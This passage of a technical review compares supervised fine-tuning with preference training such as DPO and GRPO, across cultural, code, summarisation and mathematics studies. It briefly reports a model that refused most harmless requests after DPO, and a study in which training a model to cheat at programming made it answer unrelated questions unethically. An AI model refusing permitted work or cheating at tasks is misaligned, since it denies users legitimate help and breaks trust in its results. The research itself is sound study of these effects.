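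Refusals are easy to demonstrate because they resemble one another. SEA-Lion started with a refusal rate of only 9.3%, so it had a lot to learn from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 98.5%, which left preference training little room to improve it.

### Arab customs in two languages

Cultural norms are more varied. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArabPref, a dataset about everyday conduct in 22 countries. It covers 200 aspects of life, from greetings to business dress, and the right answer often depends on the country. The preferred answers on alcohol, for instance, range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon.

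The 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Arabic, each contrast a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from travel guides, official advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. Native speakers rejected 15% of the English test pairs, including 112 of the 144 about Somalia. Liang and colleagues describe this check only for the test data, so the training pairs probably contain similar errors.

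Three models were trained for three epochs with LoRA on ArabPref and the Arabic part of CARE, an existing preference dataset. SFT used the chosen answers. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the scores for cultural appropriateness. Jais is a model designed for Arabic.

| Model | Test language | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.78 | 3.85 |
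| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 3.13 | 3.36 | 3.76 | 3.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 3.41 | 4.36 | 4.38 | 4.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arabic | 3.89 | 3.94 | 4.27 | 4.32 |
| Jais 7B | English | 3.41 | 4.50 | 4.39 | 3.52 |
| Jais 7B | Arabic | 3.40 | 4.42 | 4.28 | 3.86 |

In English, SFT scored highest or within 0.02 points of the highest on all three models. In Arabic, it scored highest only on Jais, while Llama did best with DPO and Qwen with KTO.

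The Arabic results may have more to do with language than with culture. Qwen's score for fluent and grammatical Arabic fell from 3.98 to 2.60 after SFT, but only to 3.94 after DPO. SFT had a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, twenty times that of DPO and KTO, so it may have changed the model more and damaged its Arabic. Jais, which has more knowledge of Arabic, had a higher fluency score after SFT, up from 3.64 to 4.20. Running SFT at a lower learning rate would have helped test this explanation.

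Liang and colleagues also asked the models 992 multiple-choice questions in each language about which behaviour suits a given country. DPO on the combined data raised Qwen's accuracy in English from 63.3% to 68.6%, while SFT lowered it to 63.0%. For Jais, DPO raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.7% and SFT lowered it to 40.4%. The researchers conclude that SFT gives limited benefits on this task.

But the SFT models in this test had trained on PALM, a different dataset of Arabic instructions, and there was no multiple-choice result for SFT on ArabPref. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o compared answers from SFT models trained on each dataset. It preferred those from the combined ArabPref data in all six comparisons, and did so 82.8% of the time for Jais in English. PALM was apparently the weaker training set for this purpose. The multiple-choice format also favours preference training, because one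 of the wrong options is usually the opposite behaviour in the same country, which closely resembles the rejected answer in a training pair.

### Keeping out an unwanted behaviour

By contrast, an experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that bad examples are needed. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) studied a known side effect of fine-tuning, which is that a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as cheating at programming, also starts to give unethical answers to unrelated questions. Kolář used SFT to teach the model to cheat while trying to prevent this side effect.

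A frozen copy of the model reviewed the answers it gave during training. When the copy judged an answer to be unethical, the procedure generated an ethical alternative, and the two became a preference pair. The training loss was

loss = SFT loss on the programming task + 0.1 × DPO loss on the ethical pairs

Every ten steps, the model answered 24 harmless questions 100 times each, and a larger Qwen model scored the answers for alignment. Over five runs, the average score was 91 ± 0.7 with the DPO term and 85 ± 2.1 without any protection. The model learned to cheat at programming equally well in both cases, and the DPO term lengthened training by only about 3%.

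Kolář also reports that attempts to steer the model "with SFT loss only (no negative examples) were not successful", and calls the negative examples critical. Kolář suggests that the misaligned versions of a model occupy a small region, which training can easily avoid once it has found that region. This is at least plausible for a task with many acceptable answers, such as replying ethically, where making one answer more likely may do little to remove a bad habit. Refusals in the Singlish experiment, by contrast, were nearly always the same kind of reply.

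The evidence for this is thin, however. The paper gives no scores for the SFT-only runs and doesn't describe their settings, so the failure may have come from too few examples or too low a weight. The effect that the training was meant to prevent was also small. The judge often gave 85 or 90 to answers that it disagreed with but that a person would consider harmless. A method that steers the model's activations scored 90 ± 0.8, so preference pairs are probably not the only solution.

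### Filling gaps in code

Code completion is closer to having one right answer. An editor gives the model the code before and after a gap, and the model fills the gap. Small models often use methods or variables that don't exist in the project.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) took gaps from public code in eight programming languages and used the developer's real code as the chosen answer. Three OpenAI models wrote plausible but false alternatives, for example by replacing a method's name with an invented one. Erfanian and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on the same 100,000 pairs, using DPO and ORPO on both answers and one epoch of SFT on only the chosen answers.

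The table shows the percentage of completions that exactly matched the original code. Delulu is a set of 1,950 gaps designed to catch invented names, and the other rows are more general completion tests.

| Test | Model size | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| Delulu | 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |
| Calls to libraries | 3B | 50.3 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 25.5 |
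| Calls to libraries | 7B | 53.9 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 38.1 |
| Single lines of Python | 3B | 52.4 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Single lines of Python | 7B | 40.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 8.5 |
| Several lines of Python | 3B | 27.1 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Several lines of Python | 7B | 16.1 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 3.4 |

SFT and ORPO scored similarly throughout. ORPO includes the SFT loss, so cross-entropy on the developer's code probably produced most of the gain for both methods, and the comparison with the false code added little. Most gaps in the training data were about one line long, and at 3B both models learned to write short completions even where the test required several lines.

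DPO made the models much worse on most tests. The DPO loss does little to teach stopping when both answers end in the same place, and the DPO models kept writing past the end of the gap. Erfanian and colleagues blame this for the drop, but it explains little of the 7B model's deficit on Delulu. When they cut the completions to the correct number of lines, its score rose only from 24.2 to 25.8.

Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because the two answers in each pair are so similar. The probabilities of the chosen answers would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

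The DPO loss may not be the only problem, because SFT also did badly with less data. The 7B model's Delulu score was 42.9 before SFT, 18.7 after SFT on 5,000 examples, 26.9 after 20,000 and 61.7 after 50,000. Short training seems to have harmed this model whatever the loss, but the paper has no DPO results for different amounts of data.

Erfanian and colleagues balanced the main training set by programming language and type of error, without selecting for difficulty, and SFT never saw the false answers. They nevertheless suggest that SFT did so well because its examples were chosen for difficulty. Harder examples did give higher scores in a smaller experiment, where they measured how often each false answer fooled three judge models, then trained separately on 5,000 examples from each level of difficulty. The Delulu score was 32.7 with easy examples, 37.4 with medium and 37.7 with hard, all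 below the untrained model's score.

Exact match also suits SFT because it requires the developer's own wording, which cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce. A different completion that works equally well scores zero.

### When a better answer may exist

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* recommends SFT alone when a program can verify that the chosen answer is as good as any other, as with correct, secure and tidy code. If a better answer might exist, as with fast, simple or short code, it recommends SFT followed by DPO.

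The rule rests on a theorem that a DPO loss of zero, unlike an SFT loss of zero, can leave much of the probability on answers other than the chosen one. The team proves this with the earlier three-answer example. Moving probability to other answers might lead the model to a better one, but only if the chosen answer isn't already the best possible.

The theorem is correct for the training prompts, but it doesn't cover the new problems used in the tests. The DPO loss also doesn't direct the remaining probability towards better programs, so that probability could just as easily go to programs that don't work.

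To test the rule, the team trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for up to five epochs, using 3,145 to 9,077 pairs for each property. In the speed data, for example, both programs solved the problem, and the chosen one needed fewer processor instructions. Each model then wrote five programs for each of 500 test problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one program passed all the tests and had the desired property. For security, the score is the share of secure answers on a separate benchmark. The table gives averages over the six models, in per cent.

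| Property | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Secure | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| Tidy | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Fast | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Simple | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |

The results support half of the rule. Adding DPO after SFT didn't improve correctness on any of the six models and made little difference to security, but it didn't clearly help with speed or simplicity either. On speed, SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone for four models, by only one or two problems out of 500 each time, and lost by 13 problems for another. SFT alone did better on simplicity for five of the six models. The team does report that the combination did better on short code.

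DPO made working programs faster. Among the programs that passed all the tests, the average share that ran faster than the reference solution rose from 83.6% after SFT to 86.2% after SFT and DPO. The overall speed score didn't rise, apparently because fewer problems had a working program. The speed pairs contained only working programs, so they gave DPO no direct information about correctness, and the models seem to have become somewhat worse at writing correct programs.

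To avoid having to choose, the team also proposes a loss that combines the two methods:

loss = α × DPO loss + (1 − α) × SFT loss

α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the chosen answer. SFT gets most of the weight while the answer is unlikely, and DPO gets more as the model learns it. The team reports that this does at least as well as the better of the two separate strategies. However, routine tokens can raise α early. If the typical token has a probability of 0.9, DPO gets 90% of the weight, even if the model is unsure of the one token that matters.

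### What a rejected answer adds

When only one answer is right, demonstrating it also shows that all the others are wrong. This may be why the false completions added so little in the infilling experiment.

When many answers are acceptable, a demonstration makes it less clear which features the developer wants the model to learn. An answer that supports immigration also has a certain length, tone and layout, and the developer might care about any of these. Adding a second answer that differs only in stance shows that stance is the relevant feature. If the two answers differ mainly in style, as most pairs in UltraFeedback do, the model learns style. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings likewise worked because the number of headings was the only intended difference between the answers.

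Preference training can help little even when the pairs differ in the property being tested. In the code-preference study, the team made the security pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into one version of each program, but DPO alone raised security by only 1.6 points, compared with 13.8 for SFT on the secure versions. The inserted flaws may have been unlike those the models produce themselves, in which case making them less likely would do little good, but that wouldn't explain why SFT helped so much.

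Preference training can also help on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, if the model finds the right answer only some of the time. In *Sequent-Prover*, DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts by more than it raised accuracy per attempt. Small improvements in accuracy can have large effects on reliability. If attempts are independent, raising the success rate on a problem from 90% to 95% raises the chance of solving it four times in a row from 66% to 81%. But continued SFT improved reliability as much as DPO did, so training on rejected attempts may not have been necessary.

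## Whether the gain comes from comparisons, better-chosen examples or fresh samples

Suppose a developer samples several answers from a model, scores them and runs DPO on the best and the worst. This differs from ordinary SFT in three ways. The rejected answers contain information about what to avoid, the scoring selects better answers to imitate, and the answers are on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained. Any of these could explain a higher score. The reversed-pair controls showed that it matters which answer is labeled better, but they can't separate the effect of comparison from that of selection, because both depend on that label.

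### What the likelihood theorems prove

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why reinforcement learning helps when its reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO can use directly. They describe fine-tuning in general as minimising

KL(data, p) + β × KL(p, p_ref)

The first term is smallest when the model p makes the data as likely as possible, and the second keeps p close to the reference model. When the data are demonstrations, minimising the first term is SFT. For preference pairs, the data are the outcomes of comparisons, so the first term measures how well the model predicts which answer people chose.

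Offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed set of pairs, while online methods such as RLHF train on new answers that the model writes. Swamy and colleagues prove that both have the same optimal solutions if training finds the exact optimum and the reward models can represent the same reward functions as the language models. The two can be compared because every language model defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives to a whole answer.

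The proof that reinforcement learning and direct training on comparisons give the same model is short if an entropy bonus replaces the reference model. Fitting a reward to the comparisons gives r(y) = log q(y) for some language model q. Direct training gives the same q, because it maximises the same likelihood over the same set of functions. The best model for reinforcement learning has probabilities proportional to exp r(y), which equals q(y) and already sums to one, so that model is also q. By the same reasoning, RLHF and DPO agree when there is a reference model, provided the network can represent the best solution.

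SFT maximises a different likelihood. Models A and B in the museum example both give "closed" a probability of 0.5, so they have the same SFT loss on that word. If "closed" is preferred to "open", model A gives that preference a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, and model B gives it 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. The theorem equates two ways of learning from pairs, but it does not imply that SFT on the chosen answers would achieve the same result.

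Another of their theorems does concern SFT. Swamy and colleagues show that if SPIN, which rejects the model's own answers in favour of demonstrations, uses a linear loss instead of DPO's logarithmic one, its expected gradient is exactly the SFT gradient. The rejected answers contribute the average of ∇ log p(y) over the model's own samples, which is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Rejecting a model's answers only because the model wrote them teaches it nothing on average. Rejected answers add information only if something marks them as worse than the model's other answers.

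The original SPIN only partly fits the theorem, since its loss is not linear and it reuses samples generated at the start of each round. On the first step every pair has the same weight, so the expected update has the same direction as in SFT. SPIN's advantage over continued SFT must therefore come from later in training or from differences in tuning.

### Fresh answers with the same human comparisons

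If the assumptions held in practice, online training would have no advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models. They trained each model with one epoch of SFT, then one epoch of DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and ran DPO with the highest-ranked summary as chosen and the lowest-ranked as rejected. The loss and hyperparameters stayed the same. The table, from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human one.

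| Training | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human comparisons, two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on fresh answers from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human comparisons, then on fresh answers | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Fresh summaries added about six points at both model sizes without any new human judgements. The table can't show how much of this gain came from selection, because there was no SFT run on the highest-ranked fresh summaries. The models in the SFT row were trained only on summaries written by Reddit users, so their results can't substitute for that run.

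Nearly tripling the number of posts used for fresh answers raised the win rate by 0.5 points or less, so more prompts did not explain the gain. The source of the answers mattered more. In another run, the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. Ordinary DPO scored 56.8 when trained on these pairs and 49.7 when trained on the human comparisons, whose summaries came from many different models. A further round of training on fresh answers from the DPO model raised the score to 65.2. Training on the model's own answers seems to help, although GPT-4o was both labeller and judge.

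### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. The reward model that scores them learned from the original comparisons, so the scores contain no new information about what people want. They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so the reward model can learn a good rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all language models.

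Some of their results support this. A separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward, with a likelihood of 0.593 against 0.526 at 1.4 billion parameters. The DPO figure may understate how well it ranks answers, because a small β pulls its predictions towards one half even when the ranking is correct. But the separate reward model was also better at picking the best of several summaries, which depends only on ranking. A reward model much smaller than the language model did this about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network.

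They also predicted that online training would stop helping if judging were no easier than writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. In another, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference text. Overlap went from 0.354 to 0.352 with online training, and to 0.358 with a second epoch of ordinary DPO.

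Both results fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the reference text is probably inaccurate, so training on its scores probably wouldn't help much. In the two-word test, sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, may have produced few distinct summaries to compare. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they considered.

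### Imitating only the best answers

Filtered SFT is the simplest way to use selection without comparisons. The model generates several answers, a program or reward model scores them, and SFT trains the model on those that pass.

Suppose model A samples many answers to the museum question and a filter removes "open" and "purple". Of the remaining answers, 56% are "closed" and 44% are "shut". The average gradient is then −0.056 for "closed", −0.044 for "shut" and +0.05 for each of the wrong words. Training makes both correct words more likely and both wrong words less likely, even though the loss includes no rejected answers. SFT on a single demonstration of "closed" would have made "shut" less likely, because the demonstration, unlike the filter, gives no information that "shut" is also correct.

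Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Let R(y) be the reward of an answer and u(y) = p(y) / p_ref(y), where p_ref is now the model that wrote the answers. The average reward of the trained model p is the average of u(y)R(y) over answers from p_ref. Because u is never less than 1 + log u, and the rewards are not negative,

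average reward ≥ average of R(y) × [1 + log p(y) − log p_ref(y)]

Only R(y) log p(y) depends on the trained model. If R is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, maximising the right-hand side is the same as SFT on the accepted answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is SFT with better answers weighted more heavily.

The bound is exact when p equals p_ref but loosens as the model changes. Once an accepted answer is ten times as likely under p as under p_ref, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only 3.3. Qin and Springenberg therefore weight the SFT loss by p / p_ref, a method they call importance-weighted SFT. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed proximal SFT, later found that importance weighting behaved much like proximal SFT during training but finished with lower scores.

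*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that filtering out negative examples keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the accepted answers, so the model must generate new answers before it can improve much further. *Agent Q* (2024) likewise reports that filtered SFT tends to do worse than reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

Choosing correct answers may also matter less than choosing answers with useful reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes SFT of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 solutions with correct final answers or 19,000 with wrong ones, for the same problems. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 5 to 10% lower, but it still beat the developer's instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024. The wrong solutions contained long reasoning with checks and alternative approaches, much of which was worth imitating.

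### Reweighting the tokens

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also start from reinforcement learning. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own answers, in which the demonstrated answer has a reward of 1/p(y) and every other answer has none. The reward becomes enormous when the demonstration is unlikely, and they blame this for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), is the weighted SFT from Xie and colleagues' comparison, whose weights cancel the 1/p factor:

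DFT loss = −Σ w(yₜ) log p(yₜ), where w(yₜ) = p(yₜ) and training treats w as a constant

When the model assigns a demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, DFT reduces the upward push on that token from 0.99 to about 0.01, so low-probability tokens have little effect on training.

Wu and colleagues tested DFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in two settings. In the first, the model trained on 100,000 worked solutions from an existing dataset. In the second, the model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions before fine-tuning, and a program checked them. Filtered SFT and DFT used about 140,000 correct answers, while DPO used 100,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, sampled new answers throughout training. The scores are averages over five mathematics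 tests.

| Training | Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.92 |
| SFT | Existing solutions | 18.01 |
| DFT | Existing solutions | 31.58 |
| DPO | The model's own, sampled once | 23.20 |
| Filtered SFT | The model's own, sampled once | 23.97 |
| DFT | The model's own, sampled once | 35.43 |
| PPO | The model's own, sampled throughout | 28.66 |
| GRPO | The model's own, sampled throughout | 32.00 |

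Filtered SFT did about as well as DPO on answers from the same source, so there is no sign that the incorrect answers helped. Replacing the existing solutions with the model's own correct ones added 6.0 points to SFT and 3.9 to DFT. Switching from SFT to DFT added 13.6 points with the existing solutions and 11.5 with the model's own. DFT's token weights made more difference than the source of the answers or the use of comparisons.

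DFT's scores are more convincing than the explanation for them. In the derivation, the weight is the probability of the whole answer, but that version scored 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. Only the token-level approximation worked well. Wu and colleagues also sampled test answers at a temperature of 1, which produces unlikely tokens more often than a low temperature does. DFT makes many likely tokens even more likely, so part of its advantage may come from sampling fewer unlikely tokens during testing.

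On factual questions from Natural Questions, DFT lowered the score from 31.24% to 30.14%, while SFT raised it to 36.62%. DFT's loss gives little weight to tokens the model doesn't expect, so the model can't learn many new facts from it. This may also be why plain SFT beat weighted SFT on one of Xie and colleagues' medical models.

### Learning only from mistakes

The most direct test of the value of rejected answers is to train without correct ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning into two parts. In each round, a model wrote eight answers to each problem and a program checked them. One version of training only raised the probability of correct answers, and the other only lowered the probability of incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, the latter with its long reasoning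 mode turned off, on 7,500 problems from MATH.

After training only on its incorrect answers, Qwen3-4B had a 94.0% chance of solving a MATH test problem in one attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO, which uses both correct and incorrect answers. Training only on correct answers did not improve this model. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy, but with more than eight attempts per problem, that model solved fewer problems than before training. Training only on incorrect answers kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers about as varied as before.

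For example, suppose model B samples "open" and training penalises that word. The logit of "closed" rises by 0.50, those of "shut" and "purple" rise by 0.05 each, and that of "open" falls by 0.60. The chance of conveying the right meaning rises from 55% to 76%, compared with 73% after one SFT step on "closed". Most of the probability taken from "open" goes to "closed", because that was already the most likely alternative. If "purple" had been the most likely alternative, it would have gained most of that probability instead.

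Fresh sampling helps to correct such errors because, if "purple" becomes likely, the model soon samples it and training penalises that too. A fixed list of rejected answers can't correct errors this way. It can also include answers the model would almost never write, and lowering the probability of those answers causes the squeezing effect. The result shows that penalising mistakes can be enough for a capable model with fresh samples and a reliable checker, but not that the rejected answers in a fixed preference dataset are as useful.

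In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) report that during one phase of training on multiple-choice questions, each negative example improved accuracy much more than an example did in SFT on correct answers alone. Plausible wrong answers helped most, and training on correct answers barely reduced the probability of those wrong answers. In the code-completion experiment, by contrast, plausible false completions added little to SFT. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) follows up by proposing to train a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

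In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues more generally for negative feedback. Which answer is better depends on the reader and the situation, but many errors are separate and easy to check. Cheng argues that each prohibition rules out more bad answers, so with enough of them, whatever remains will be acceptable. But a model can satisfy any list of prohibitions by refusing to answer, and the Singlish model trained with DPO alone did refuse most harmless requests. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still need positive preferences.

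### Fresh samples as a source of new information

How much new information sampling adds depends on what scores the answers. In the summarisation experiment, the reward model had learned only from existing comparisons, while a program that checks mathematics provides a new, correct label for every answer the model writes. Gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics may therefore come from these extra labels as well as from training on the model's own answers.

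In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT implicitly learns a reward for each token. They recover this reward from an SFT model and use it for reinforcement learning, so the reward comes from demonstrations rather than preference pairs. The resulting models beat the original SFT models on instruction-following tests. Fresh samples can evidently help without human comparisons, but a fair control would also give SFT the extra training.

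These factors are easily mixed, as a chip-design experiment shows. In *TOPCELL*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to rearrange the transistors in standard cells, the small circuits that make up larger chips. Each test cell started with a layout that software could not wire up. The model chose a connection around which to swap transistors, and the software tried again. During training, the reward came from a neural network that predicts whether wiring will succeed.

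Before training, 53.0% of the cells could be wired using the model's choices. SFT on one high-scoring swap per cell raised this to 57%. GRPO reached 75% within ten steps and peaked at 77.3%. Song, Sun and colleagues conclude that SFT can only imitate its training data, while GRPO can explore and find better designs.

But GRPO also received much more information. For each cell, it trained on the scores of several swaps, good and bad, while SFT trained only on the first swap with the highest score. Other swaps might have worked equally well, and SFT on a single answer lowers their probability just as it lowers the probability of "shut". The two methods also used the same training settings, which may have included GRPO's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a low rate for SFT. SFT on all the high-scoring swaps, with a learning rate chosen for SFT, would have been a stronger baseline.

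### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell the three explanations apart, an experimenter could start every run from the same SFT model and use the same prompts and scorer. The answers would come from one of three sources: other models, the starting model sampled only before training, or the current model sampled throughout training. Each source would be tested with three kinds of training: SFT on a random answer, SFT on the highest-scoring answer, and a preference loss on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The nine runs would use the same number of scored answers and similar compute, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

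If better-chosen examples explain the gain, SFT on the best answer should beat SFT on a random one and come close to the preference loss. If the rejected answers matter, the preference loss should still beat SFT on the best answer, wherever the answers come from. If fresh samples matter, both methods should improve when the answers come from the current model. SFT on random answers from the current model serves as a control, since its average gradient is zero and it should barely change the model.

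Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Wu and colleagues compared filtered SFT with DPO on answers sampled once and found them nearly equal. Swamy and colleagues compared DPO on old and fresh answers and found a gap of about six points. The nine runs are also worth repeating with two scorers (a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons and a program that checks each answer) to find out how much of the benefit of fresh samples comes from new labels. A DFT version of each SFT run would show whether an apparent need for comparisons comes from how SFT weights tokens.
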